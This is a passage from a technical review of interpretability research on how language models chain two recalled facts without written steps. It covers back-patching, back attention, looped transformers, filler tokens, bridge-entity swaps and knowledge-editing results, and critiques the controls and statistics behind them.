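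In the example where only layer 7 holds the link to Ono, copying the state from layer 9 to layer 6 would give layer 7 a representation of Lennon. The experimenter can do this without knowing that the bridge entity is Lennon.

They tried this on questions that a model got wrong despite answering each hop correctly on its own. The table shows the share of these failures that at least one layer pair fixed. It also gives the number of possible layer pairs and the change in the average layer at which Patchscopes first found the bridge entity at the end of the first-hop phrase.

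| Model | Possible layer pairs | Repaired, end of first-hop phrase | Repaired, last token | Bridge entity in failures, compared with correct cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% | 0.2 layers later |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% | 0.3 layers earlier |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% | 3.0 layers later |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% | 2.1 layers later |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% | 0.5 layers earlier |
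| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% | 1.3 layers later |

In LLaMA 2 13B, successful patches at the last token mostly went from upper layers to lower ones, as the hypothesis predicts. At the end of the first-hop phrase, most of the successful source layers were low, around where the first hop takes place. Biran and colleagues suggest that these patches give the model a better chance of completing the first hop, which is somewhat different from fixing a second hop that comes too late.

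### Whether the repairs beat chance

The success rates are hard to interpret because a single working pair is enough. Suppose that each pair in a 32-layer model had one chance in a thousand of turning a wrong answer into the right one by luck. If the pairs were independent, the share of failures with at least one lucky pair would be

1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 39%

which matches the rate for LLaMA 3 8B at the end of the first-hop phrase. With the 3,160 pairs of an 80-layer model, it would be 96%. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the pairs aren't independent and the true figures would be lower, but the example shows how little luck per pair it would take.

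Back-patching is also more likely to correct an answer by chance than a random guess at a name is to be right. In 33 to 65% of the failures, Patchscopes could already find the right answer at the last token, so the model may often have been close to giving it. Any disturbance might then have made it the top prediction. Across the six models, back-patching at the last token tended to work more often where the answer was more often readable there beforehand (rank correlation 0.77, though six models are very few).

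However, at the end of the first-hop phrase, Pythia 6.9B had more repairs than LLaMA 3 70B with less than a sixth as many pairs, so the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation.

Biran and colleagues report no control for chance. They do report that back-patching keeps 100% of the correct answers correct, but this is a weak check because it also requires only one successful pair of layers. Copying a state back by a single layer often changes very little, so almost any correct answer should stay correct under at least one patch.

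Better controls would include:

- making the same number of random changes to the state, each about as large as a back-patch
- copying in a later state from an unrelated question
- choosing the best layer pair on half of the questions and testing it on the other half, including questions that the model already answers correctly

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, ran a version of the first control on a different task. They gave Gemma 2 9B short texts mixed with unrelated sentences. In one example, someone holding a fishing rod sees a bank, and the model had to say whether the bank was a geographical feature. They argue that the model often fails because the question's tokens draw information from "bank" before the model has settled its meaning. Back-patching the state at "bank" raised accuracy considerably.

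For the control, they added random noise to the state instead. They tried 20 noisy versions at every second layer in the first half of the model and counted it as a success if any version worked. This helped only slightly. But the noise was 1% or 5% of the size of the state's values, and a state from several layers later probably differs by much more. The control therefore makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The task also doesn't involve chaining two recalled facts.

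Lepori and colleagues also tested a "frozen" version of back-patching, which holds the copied state fixed from the target layer up to the source layer. Later tokens can attend to the state at earlier layers, but the layers in between can't process it again. This worked about as well as ordinary back-patching, so on their task the benefit came from earlier availability rather than extra processing.

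The same experiment at "*Imagine*" would show whether the representation of Lennon has to pass through the lower layers again or only has to be readable at an earlier layer. At the last token, a frozen patch couldn't change the first token of the answer, because no later position reads that state before the model produces the token, and the layers above the source would receive the same input as before. The corrected answers from patching at the last token must therefore come from running layers again on the copied state, but this doesn't show whether those layers retrieve the missing fact or merely disturb the prediction.

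### Whether failures are actually late

A more direct prediction is that the bridge entity appears in later layers when a model fails. This holds in LLaMA 3 8B, where it appears at layer 11.9 on average in the failures and 8.9 in the correct cases. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appears slightly earlier in the failures, and in LLaMA 2 7B the difference is negligible. Pythia 6.9B also has the highest repair rate at this position, so back-patching in that model seems to fix something other than an unusually late bridge entity.

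These averages aren't a decisive test either. In the 32-layer example, the model could identify Lennon at layer 9 and fail because the link to Ono is in layer 7. On another question, it might identify the bridge entity at layer 11 and succeed because the second fact is in layer 13. A test would need to compare the two layers on each question, and Patchscopes doesn't show where the second fact is stored.

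The timing of the transfer to the last token is some evidence for the other kind of failure, in which attention reads the state too soon. In five of the six models, Biran and colleagues detected this transfer at earlier layers in the failures than in the correct cases. For LLaMA 3 70B, they detected it at layer 20.1 on average in the failures and 29.1 in the correct cases.

The attention-blocking experiment used different standards for correctly and incorrectly answered questions. When the model had answered correctly, blocking counted as having an effect only if the model lost the right answer. When it had answered incorrectly, any change in the generated text counted. Wrong answers may be less stable, so this difference could make the transfer of information seem earlier than it was.

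Liu and colleagues explain back-patching's repairs without assuming that the second hop comes too late. They think the model fails when its lower layers recall the later facts too weakly, or when attention in the upper layers doesn't pick out the answer strongly enough. Back-patching would then help by restoring the weak recall in the lower layers. Consistent with this, they found that entities from the later hops were less often readable in failed questions. A late bridge entity would be one cause of weak recall, but a model could also recall a fact weakly at the right time, perhaps because the two-hop wording differs from the wording it learned.

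### Recalling facts about images

The clearest evidence that late identification can prevent recall comes from questions about pictures. A model asked which country the glacier in a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier is in must first identify the glacier and then recall its country. Venhoff and colleagues treat this as a two-hop problem, although the first hop is visual recognition rather than recall of a stored fact.

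Of 14 models that accept images, 11 did worse with images than with text-only versions of the same tasks, even though the comparison used only images whose subject the model could name. For example, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 28% of the questions correctly with images, while its underlying text model answered 44% correctly when it read the name instead.

Researchers trained simple classifiers to name the subject from the hidden states at each layer, to find out when the models identified it. In three LLaVA models with large drops in accuracy, the classifiers did poorly until the middle-to-late layers. In two other models with little or no drop, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the classifiers did well from the start. Only these two models recalled facts using the same early layers as their text-only versions.

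Venhoff and colleagues then took questions that the text model answered correctly and the LLaVA version did not. They copied the outputs of early feed-forward layers from the text model into the LLaVA model, at the position where they calculated the patch should help most. This repaired 35% of the failures. Copying the same outputs to random positions repaired 16%, and back-patching repaired 13%.

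These back-patching rates are far lower than Biran and colleagues' 32 to 66%. One likely reason is that Venhoff and colleagues used one fixed range of source and target layers for each model instead of counting the best of hundreds of pairs. The tasks also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison how many of the earlier repairs were due to chance. The random-position patches still contained the text model's information about the subject, so their result doesn't measure chance alone either.

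*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) tested whether back-patching helps image models because the information arrives sooner or because it receives more processing. As a control, the researchers back-patched equivalent prompts with text in place of the image. Text is in a usable form from the start, so any improvement on those prompts would come mainly from the extra processing. In most combinations of model and task, the image prompts gained more than the text prompts at a majority of the layer pairs tested, which favours earlier availability as the main cause.

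### Back attention

Back-patching needs an experimenter to choose the layers, and Biran and colleagues don't present it as a practical way to answer questions. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) trained a model to do something similar on its own.

Their prompts put the relations in the opposite order, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model can't make the first hop at the position of "Mozart" because "mother" comes later, so the earliest it can do so is the next position. In LLaMA 2 7B, they found that layers 7 to 20 mostly retrieve general information about an entity, while layers 20 to 31 combine it with a relation to produce an answer. If the model needs both stages to get from Mozart to his mother Maria, almost no layers are left for getting from Maria to her husband Leopold.

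They examined 568 such questions in which all three entities are people, and compared how highly the model ranked the right answer and two likely errors. Of the three, the right answer ranked highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity ("Maria" instead of "Leopold") in 42.4%, and the equivalent of Mozart's own spouse in 5.3%.

In the failures, the last token drew strongly on the state at "mother" at about layer 28. The remaining three or so layers raised the probability of Leopold, but the copied state raised the probability of Maria even more. Yu and colleagues therefore say that their results "partially align" with the lateness hypothesis. The upper layers can still perform some of the second hop, but the bridge entity often ends up more probable than the answer.

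Back attention lets a lower layer read from higher ones. The model first runs the whole question normally. An added attention step at a chosen layer then computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d)VW

where the queries Q come from that layer's own input and the keys K and values V come from the states of higher layers. Comparing queries with keys determines how much to read from each state, V contains the information to copy, d is the length of the query vectors, and W converts the result back to the model's format. The model adds this result to the lower layer's input and runs the layers again from there. Unlike back-patching, it can copy information between positions, and training determines which positions and layers it uses.

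Yu and colleagues added this step at layer 6 of four existing models and trained only the new weights. Accuracy on a two-hop dataset from Biran and colleagues rose sharply:

| Model | Before | With back attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |

On the Mozart question, the last token's layer 6 read mainly from layers 27 to 30 at "mother", just where Maria should be.

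But the table compares a trained model with an untrained one, so some of the gain could come from practice with the question format or from learning which answers are common. Training the same models on the same questions with a similar number of new weights, but without access to higher layers, would show how much of the improvement depends on that access.

In another experiment that partly addresses this, they trained back attention separately at each layer of an older Llama model on additions of three numbers. Accuracy was 67.1% without back attention. It peaked at 93.2% with back attention at layer 6, then fell steadily as they moved it to higher layers. Every version had the same training, so the decline suggests that the information helps more when more layers remain to process it. This is evidence for a timing effect in arithmetic, but the effect may not carry over to stored facts.

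### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times, so it can use a fact stored once in those layers for the second hop on a later pass. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues found that, on synthetic reasoning tasks such as addition, looping a small stack of layers worked nearly as well as a non-looped model with the same total depth.

Thinking Machines Lab released a looped language model, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), 12 of its 24 layers run three times per token. Each token therefore goes through 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layer steps, although the model stores weights for only 24 layers.

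The research version released alongside it had a time horizon without written steps of 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. It didn't improve on knowledge benchmarks, but it did get better at GraphWalks, which tests following links in a graph supplied in the prompt.

Neither the time horizon nor the knowledge benchmarks test two-hop recall directly. If the second hop comes too late in the layers, making more passes should clearly improve the model's ability to chain facts but improve its recall of single facts little or not at all. Researchers could test this with two-hop questions whose separate hops the model answers correctly in one pass, by measuring how many of the full questions it answers correctly as it makes more passes.

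Looping might still not fix every late second hop. Only the middle layers repeat, so after the first pass the model would still be unable to retrieve a fact stored in the layers below them.

Training also affects when facts become available. Using invented facts, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) found in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* that storing more facts delayed retrieval when training scored only the final pass. Scoring every pass during training largely removed the delay.

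### Why extra positions help without adding depth

Filler text and repeated questions raise two-hop accuracy in some recent models, which is a problem for any explanation based only on a shortage of layers. The hidden state at position i after layer l depends only on states from the layer below, at that position and earlier ones:

h(i, l) = f(h(1, l − 1), …, h(i, l − 1))

Each step in a chain of computation therefore has to move up one layer. In a 32-layer model, 300 extra positions add 300 × 32 = 9,600 hidden-state updates, but no chain from the input to the answer's first token can be longer than 32 layers. The length of the longest such chain is the computation's serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a version that measures how much sequential computation a system can do without passing through readable text.

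The final token can use attention to read results stored at the filler positions, according to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Filler placed before the question shouldn't help in this way, because the results stored there can't depend on the question.

The ability to benefit from filler tokens seems fairly recent. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that filler made no difference to Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks, but *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that it raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 45% to 51% without written steps.

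*Reading Between the Dots* provides evidence that some models compute at the filler positions. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks that included retrieving facts, the researchers swapped the stored internal states at these positions between two examples, and the models' answers swapped too. The filler could also help by changing how a model interprets the prompt.

The gains from filler don't refute the lateness hypothesis, which concerns when the bridge entity becomes available as well as the total number of layers. Suppose each position has a 20% chance of identifying the bridge entity early enough for the second hop. If five positions had independent chances, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of the time. The second hop would then start in time more often, even with the same number of layers.

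Extra positions could equally help by strengthening recall that was weak but not late, as Liu and colleagues' account would suggest. Measuring in which layer the bridge entity first appears, with and without filler, could help distinguish the two explanations. Filler that makes it appear in lower layers would support the timing explanation, but if it appears in the same layers and more strongly, weak recall is the more likely problem.

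## Computing the bridge entity or mapping straight to the answer

Replacing a model's internal representation of the bridge entity should change its answer if the model uses that entity to reach the answer, but not if it maps the question straight to the answer. When researchers have tried this, the answer has often changed. But models also answer some questions correctly when researchers can't detect the bridge entity inside them, and it is harder to show that the models skip it in those cases.

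### Replacing Texas with California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The source entity is Dallas, the bridge entity is Texas, and the model correctly answers "Austin".

Tracing this through individual neurons is difficult because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The researchers instead trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers that uses 30 million features. Each feature is active on only a small share of text and often represents one recognisable concept, which they identified by looking at the passages that activate it. For a given prompt, they graphed how the active features influence one another and grouped features with similar meanings.

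In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the Dallas features activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from the Dallas features to the features that promote "Austin", without passing through Texas, so both routes can contribute to the same answer.

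The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

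They then replaced the bridge entity, Texas, with California. They found features for California by running the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", which connects directly to "Austin", so here the bridge entity outweighed the direct path. However, they suppressed features by pushing them to negative values, which is a stronger change than switching them off, so the swap doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes.

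The experiment is also only a partial test of the strong claim. The California features came from a prompt in which the model had inferred the state, so the result shows that one inferred state can replace another. The same features are probably active when a text names California, since the researchers label features from ordinary text, but a better test would take them from a prompt that names the state.

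We also don't know how typical the Dallas prompt is. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. In a later Anthropic experiment on a second model, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 legs to 6, but this result doesn't show how often such swaps work.

### Injecting and erasing the bridge entity

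Researchers had tried simpler versions of this test before. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, added the bridge entity to two sizes of GPT-2. At a chosen layer, they changed the attention output a to

a + τ(u1 + … + uq)

where u1 to uq are the unembedding vectors for the tokens in the entity's name and τ sets the strength. For the prompt "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", injecting "The Great Barrier Reef" raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

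At the best layer and strength for each model and dataset, the probability of the right answer rose by between 45% and 424% on average. Injecting common words at the same place changed it by between −17% and +18% on average, so the content of the injection matters. But the 424% comes from a dataset on which the smaller GPT-2 gave the right answer an average probability below 0.1%, and multiplying that probability by five still leaves it below 1%. Sakarvadia and colleagues also chose the best layer and strength using the same prompts on which they measured the increase.

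Injecting the name could also make the correct answer more likely without a second hop, because "Great Barrier Reef" makes "Australia" more likely in almost any sentence. To rule this out, an experimenter could inject the same name into questions with different second hops and check that a different answer becomes more likely each time.

In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) first examined 200 wrong answers that LLaMA 2 7B gave to two-hop questions whose hops it could answer separately. In 36% of them, the model stopped at the bridge entity. Asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN is a citizen, for example, it answered "France". In another 12%, it seemed to link the source directly to the answer. Asked for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia, it named Italy instead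 of England, perhaps because Chinaglia was Italian. These errors suggest that the same model can fail either by computing the bridge entity without completing the second hop or by mapping the source straight to a wrong answer.

To test whether the bridge entity affects the answer, Li and colleagues erased it from the last token's hidden state. They changed the state so that the logit lens gave the bridge entity's tokens the lowest score in the vocabulary, while keeping the other scores as close as possible to their original values. Doing this in layers 15 to 20 made the correct answer less probable. Erasing random tokens had almost no effect.

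This is evidence that the model needs the bridge entity, but random tokens are a weak control. A hidden state has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so erasing "France" also changes the scores of tokens with similar vectors, probably including "Paris". A better control would erase a token that isn't the bridge entity but whose vector is equally close to the answer's.

Li and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that were failing. They ran the model on each two-hop question and on the one-hop question that names the bridge entity, then copied the output of one component at a time from the one-hop run into the two-hop run. Copying the attention output at the last token in layer 18 or 19 raised the probability of the correct answer most. But this output may already contain the answer in the one-hop run, so copying it could raise the probability without supplying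 the bridge entity.

Their repair method, CREME, provides some evidence against that explanation. It edits the attention layer's output matrix so that its input on a two-hop question produces the output from the matching one-hop question. In one example, they edited LLaMA 2 using a question about the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. The creator is Edgar Allan Poe, an American. After the edit, the model also changed its answer about where the creator died from Paris to Baltimore, which is correct. A copied "United States" wouldn't explain the change to Baltimore, so the edit seems to have made Poe himself available to the model.

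Across the dataset, the edits to LLaMA 2 raised the probability of the correct answer to other questions with the same first hop by an average of 127%, compared with 1,700% for the questions used for the edits. So most of the benefit may still be specific to one answer.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) also used interventions to separate the two hops. Across 100 cases, it measured how much each attention head helped restore the bridge entity and the final answer. Heads that mainly restored the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly restored the answer, though many heads helped restore both.

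### Editing the first fact

Engineers can also edit the first fact in the model's weights, and a model that composes should then change its two-hop answer. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on questions with two to four hops. One editing method it used, ROME, alters a single feed-forward layer so that it returns a new fact about a subject. GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions correctly before editing. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but gave the correct new answer to only 7.4% of the questions, or 19.9% when it wrote out its steps.

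A shortcut from the source to the old answer could explain some of these failures. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model answered every hop correctly after the edits but still gave the old answer to the full question. This happened for at least one of three wordings of the question in 15 to 24% of cases, depending on the model and editing method. Where it happened for all three wordings, the source and the old answer tended to appear together more often in Wikipedia, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

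Ju and colleagues then located the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to the old answers and set them to zero. On questions whose source and answer often appeared together, LLaMA 2 7B then gave the old answer 21–25% of the time, down from 29–32%. But its rate of correct new answers changed by less than three percentage points. Suppressing the old answers was therefore not enough to make the model combine the new facts.

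A model that gives an old answer after fine-tuning may still be composing relations, but with an outdated fact. In an example from Shi (2026), *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuning taught a model that gelato comes from Portugal, but it still answered "Rome" when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated. The model may have memorised a link between gelato and Rome, or it may still represent the country as Italy when processing this question and correctly look up Italy's capital.

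Shi's measurements support the second explanation in many cases. After fine-tuning, models could state 97 to 100% of the new facts. For each two-hop question, Shi compared the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity with the states the original model produced when it read the old and new entities' names. In layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning.

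Shi then replaced the bridge entity, much as in the California swap, but across 213 questions. The replacement was the model's hidden state at the new entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". Shi inserted it at the end of the describing phrase, at a layer where the second hop still used that phrase. Among the original models, Qwen2.5 7B then gave the answer that matched the new entity 68% of the time, Llama 3 8B 57% and Qwen3 8B 58%. Without the insertion, the same models had correctly answered 43 to 51% of the corresponding questions about their own facts.

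The inserted state comes from a sentence that doesn't mention the source entity, so a direct map from the source can't explain these answers. Inserting it also improves the models' accuracy, which suggests that they often fail because they don't represent the bridge entity well enough.

Training can also help a model use the bridge entity. Shi added a term to fine-tuning that moves the state at the end of the describing phrase closer to the state for the named entity, without using any two-hop questions. The three models then scored 62 to 71% on the 213 questions, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. They scored only 22 to 23% when the term instead moved the state towards the entity's unembedding vector, which makes the model more likely to output the entity's name. Apparently, a state that makes a model likely to name an entity is different from one it can use in a second hop.

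In another experiment, Shi blocked later positions from attending to the describing phrase from the early layers onwards, and the models lost 40 to 48% of their correct two-hop answers. They may have reached the remaining correct answers directly, or by forming the bridge entity again at a later position.

### Tasks with no visible bridge entity

The best-known evidence for the direct route comes from Khandelwal and Pavlick, who compared the internal processing of correct answers across tasks. On 12 of their 18 tasks, Llama 3 3B correctly answered at least ten questions as well as each hop of those questions. Six of these 12 tasks are factual, and the others involve arithmetic or translating antonyms into Spanish, German or French.

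They used the logit lens at every layer and at every position from the source entity to the end of the prompt. At each one, they ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary and recorded the reciprocal rank of the bridge entity's first token:

score = 1 / rank

A token ranked first scores 1, one ranked second scores 0.5, and one ranked 20th scores 0.05. The highest score at any layer and position measures how visible the bridge entity was on that question. When a task's two steps can run in either order, as with antonyms and translation, the intermediate result from the other order also counts.

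In the antonym-then-Spanish task, the model has to find a word's antonym and translate it, going from "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico", for example. On average, the antonym peaked clearly in the middle layers before the Spanish word overtook it, as expected. In the task that goes from a film to its director's birth year, the director never became visible. The model could go from *Cape Fear* to 1942 with no sign of Martin Scorsese in between.

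The model also showed different patterns on tasks with almost the same structure, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling the result versus adding 100 and doubling the result. So the fact that a task is defined in two steps doesn't determine how a model solves it.

Individual questions seemed to fall into two groups. In 82% of them, the bridge entity's highest score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Nearly all the antonym-then-Spanish questions were in the high group and nearly all the film questions were in the low group, while the questions about adding 100 and doubling were spread more evenly. In four other models, between 77% and 85% of questions fell into one of these two groups.

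The scoring method helps to produce this two-peaked distribution, so the distribution is weaker evidence for two distinct mechanisms than it looks. A score of at least 0.5 means a rank of first or second, and a score below 0.1 means 11th or worse. Only ranks three to ten, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, fall in between. Visibility could therefore vary smoothly across questions while most scores still fell at the extremes. The sharp differences between tasks are better evidence that the processing differs.

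A visible bridge entity also didn't guarantee a correct answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at wrong answers task by task and often found that the intermediate result was visible in those cases too.

### Testing whether the visible entity matters

In an appendix, Khandelwal and Pavlick used activation patching to test whether the intermediate answers they could read from hidden states affected the model's output. They paired tasks that shared a first hop but had different second hops, such as finding a word's antonym and then translating it into Spanish or German. They took the one hidden state where the antonym was most readable in a German question and inserted it into a Spanish question about a different word.

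Suppose the Spanish question is about "bogus" and the German one is about "philosophical", whose antonym is "practical". If the copied state carries only the German answer, it should make "praktisch" more likely. If it carries "practical", it should also make the Spanish word for "practical" more likely, which is the answer to neither question.

On average, the score for the original answer fell by 0.95, while the score for the new word's antonym rose by 0.20 in Spanish and 0.24 in German. The rise in the Spanish answer is good evidence that the copied state contained something the Spanish task could use. The rise in the German answer suggests that the state also contained either the finished translation or an instruction to translate into German.

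That usable content was probably the antonym, since the researchers chose the state where the antonym was most readable. But they copied the whole state, which might also have encoded "philosophical" itself. In that case the model could have reached the Spanish answer without using the copied antonym, a problem Shi's insertions don't have.

The effects were smaller for the two tasks that start from a product and its company. In these tasks, the effects were larger on questions where the company was visible, which fits the idea that a readable bridge entity contributes to the answer.

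The film task is not in this test because no other task in the set starts by finding a film's director. The similar task about books and authors' birth years also has no partner that shares its first step. For these two tasks, the evidence of a direct route is that no bridge entity is readable and that the route correlates with how the model represents the task.

### Predicting the route from a translation

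Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model maps the source straight to the answer when its vectors already make the answer easy to reach from the source. To test this, they fitted one translation per task, from the average input vector of the source's tokens to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. They fitted each translation on 100 examples and tested it on the rest using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

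The bridge entity was less visible in tasks that the translation fitted better. Across the 12 tasks, the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in visibility (r² = 0.65). In four other models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. Accuracy was only weakly related to the fit (r² = 0.10 in Llama 3 3B), so the model wasn't simply better at the tasks that a translation describes well.

They repeated the analysis with linear maps and with maps for each hop alone. The table shows how well each fit predicts the visibility of the bridge entity in Llama 3 3B.

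| What the map connects | Translation (r²) | Linear map (r²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source to answer | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Source to bridge entity | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Bridge entity to answer | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Source to answer, with visibility measured by Patchscopes | 0.30 | 0.34 |

On average across models, linear maps gave an r² of 0.53, compared with 0.66 for translations. The linear maps may have done worse for lack of data, since a matrix has far more numbers to estimate than a translation and 100 examples are too few to determine them all. The gap therefore doesn't show that models use translations rather than matrices.

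Twelve tasks is also a small sample. If we treat them as independent, a standard 95% interval for an r² of 0.65 runs from about 0.19 to 0.89. But the tasks aren't independent, since three begin with the same list of antonyms, two begin with a product's company and two end with a country's capital. Similar results in other models don't help much with this, because they come from the same kinds of task.

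The fit of a translation may also measure something other than a link between source and answer. If x̄ is the average source vector and ȳ the average answer vector in the fitting examples, the translation with the smallest squared error adds ȳ − x̄. For a new source x, it predicts

x + (ȳ − x̄) = ȳ + (x − x̄)

The prediction is the average answer, ȳ, plus the amount by which the source differs from the average source. If those differences are small compared with ȳ, the prediction is always close to the average answer. It will then score well whenever a task's answers have similar vectors, even if it doesn't help match each source to its answer.

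Birth years are probably such a case. Llama 3 splits "1942" into "194" and "2", so the translation only has to approximate the vector for a decade, and most decades are likely to have similar vectors. The table is consistent with this concern. The translation from the bridge entity to the answer predicts the route nearly as well as the translation from the source to the answer, and both have the same targets. The translation from the source to the bridge entity has different targets and predicts almost nothing.

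A simple control would replace each translation with the average answer and check whether r² falls. If r² doesn't fall, the result wouldn't support the idea that the model represents "film to director's birth year" as a single translation. It would still be interesting, because models might well take a direct route more often when the possible answers are few and alike.

Even a perfect correlation would not show what causes what. A translation might fit because training taught the model a direct association, or the type of answer might explain both the good fit and the hidden bridge entity. A translation that fits the whole task also doesn't rule out an intermediate step, because applying two maps in turn can give the same result as applying one.

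### Whether the bridge entity is really absent

Khandelwal and Pavlick left the relations out of their prompts because a phrase such as "the birth year of the director of" might lead the model to work in two steps.

Giving a model only a list of titles and years is reasonable for finding out what it does without instructions, but the results are hard to apply to ordinary two-hop questions. "The birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*" mentions the director, whereas the list does not. Given only the list, the model might estimate a plausible year from the film's age, which would sometimes be right. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions in a separate experiment, the compositionality gap shrank more steeply as models got larger. Repeating the logit-lens readings with those instructions would show whether the director then becomes visible.

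The two tasks may also differ partly because the probe detects antonyms more easily than people. For an antonym such as "authentic", the first token is often the whole word, an ordinary word that the model could output next. For Martin Scorsese, the first token is "Martin", which carries little information about who he is. The model could represent Scorsese well enough to retrieve 1942 without being likely to output "Martin" next.

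Patchscopes should help with this, and Khandelwal and Pavlick found broadly similar patterns when they used it. But their version still looks for a single token, and the correlation with the translation's fit fell from 0.65 to 0.30. They suggest that the logit lens may be better suited to finding these intermediate results. The original correlation may also partly reflect what the logit lens can read.

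Shi's results give a more direct reason for caution. For 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5 7B could recall, the logit lens ranked the related entity among the top ten tokens in 78% of cases where the model output it. At the end of a phrase describing the same entity, the figure was at most 0.1% in layers 8 to 26. Taken alone, the lower figure would suggest that the model almost never identifies the bridge entity at the end of the phrase.

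Yet the model's hidden states at that position carried information about it. Before any edit, the layer 24 state was closer to the state for the correct named entity than to the state for the randomly chosen new one in 77% of questions, against about 50% by chance. Comparing states with those for named entities is therefore more sensitive than the logit lens, at least in this model. The same method could test whether, in the film task, the state after *Cape Fear* is closer to the model's state for Scorsese than to its states for other directors of the same period.

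If that test also found nothing, and replacing the director's representation didn't change the year, there would be a strong case for the direct route. For now, the film results are suggestive. The Dallas example gives firmer evidence that direct processing occurs alongside the compositional route, because researchers found a connection that bypasses Texas. But this evidence comes from a single prompt, and they haven't measured how much the connection contributes to the answer.

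### What edits to the second fact imply for the strong claim

The swaps with California and Japan support the weak claim, because the answer changed with the bridge entity while the source stayed the same. Shi's version also comes closer to supporting the strong claim, because the inserted state came from a sentence that names the entity. The later layers could evidently use that state to find the second fact.

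However, inserting the state for "Japan" early enough makes the rest of the computation much like answering a one-hop question about Japan. The experiment therefore shows that the one-hop operation works at the bridge entity's position when given the right input, but not that the model produces that input itself. The higher accuracy after insertion suggests that the model often doesn't. In a separate experiment on unedited models, Shi found that inserting the true bridge entity's state raised accuracy when done in the early to middle layers, but not in late ones.

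Editing the second fact is a better test of whether the model normally reuses the operation. Suppose an edit makes the model place the Burj Khalifa in Spain. If the model processes an inferred building the same way as a named one, it should then also place the world's tallest building in Spain.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to make such edits in GPT-J. They tried four of the model's 28 layers and used a prompt that encouraged it to answer without written steps.

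| Layer edited | Second fact: one-hop question correct | Second fact: two-hop question correct | First fact: two-hop question correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 79.7% | 3.9% | 28.3% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 6.7% | 22.5% |
| 15 | 52.6% | 8.9% | 14.2% |
| 20 | 28.1% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

After an edit to the second fact at layer 5, the model usually gave the new fact when a question named its subject, but almost never used it to answer a two-hop question. Editing the second fact at higher layers worked less well on one-hop questions but better on two-hop ones. Edits to the first fact worked less well on two-hop questions at higher layers, partly because the model more often failed to recall the edited fact at all.

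We would expect this if the first hop happens in lower layers than the second. It counts against the simplest version of the strong claim, in which the model can use the same stored fact equally well whether the entity is named or inferred.

Shi found similar results in newer models with the editing method AlphaEdit, which also writes facts into early feed-forward layers at the subject's name. The models answered 6 to 12% of the two-hop questions correctly when the edit changed only the second fact, compared with 30 to 58% when it changed only the first fact, whose subject the question names.

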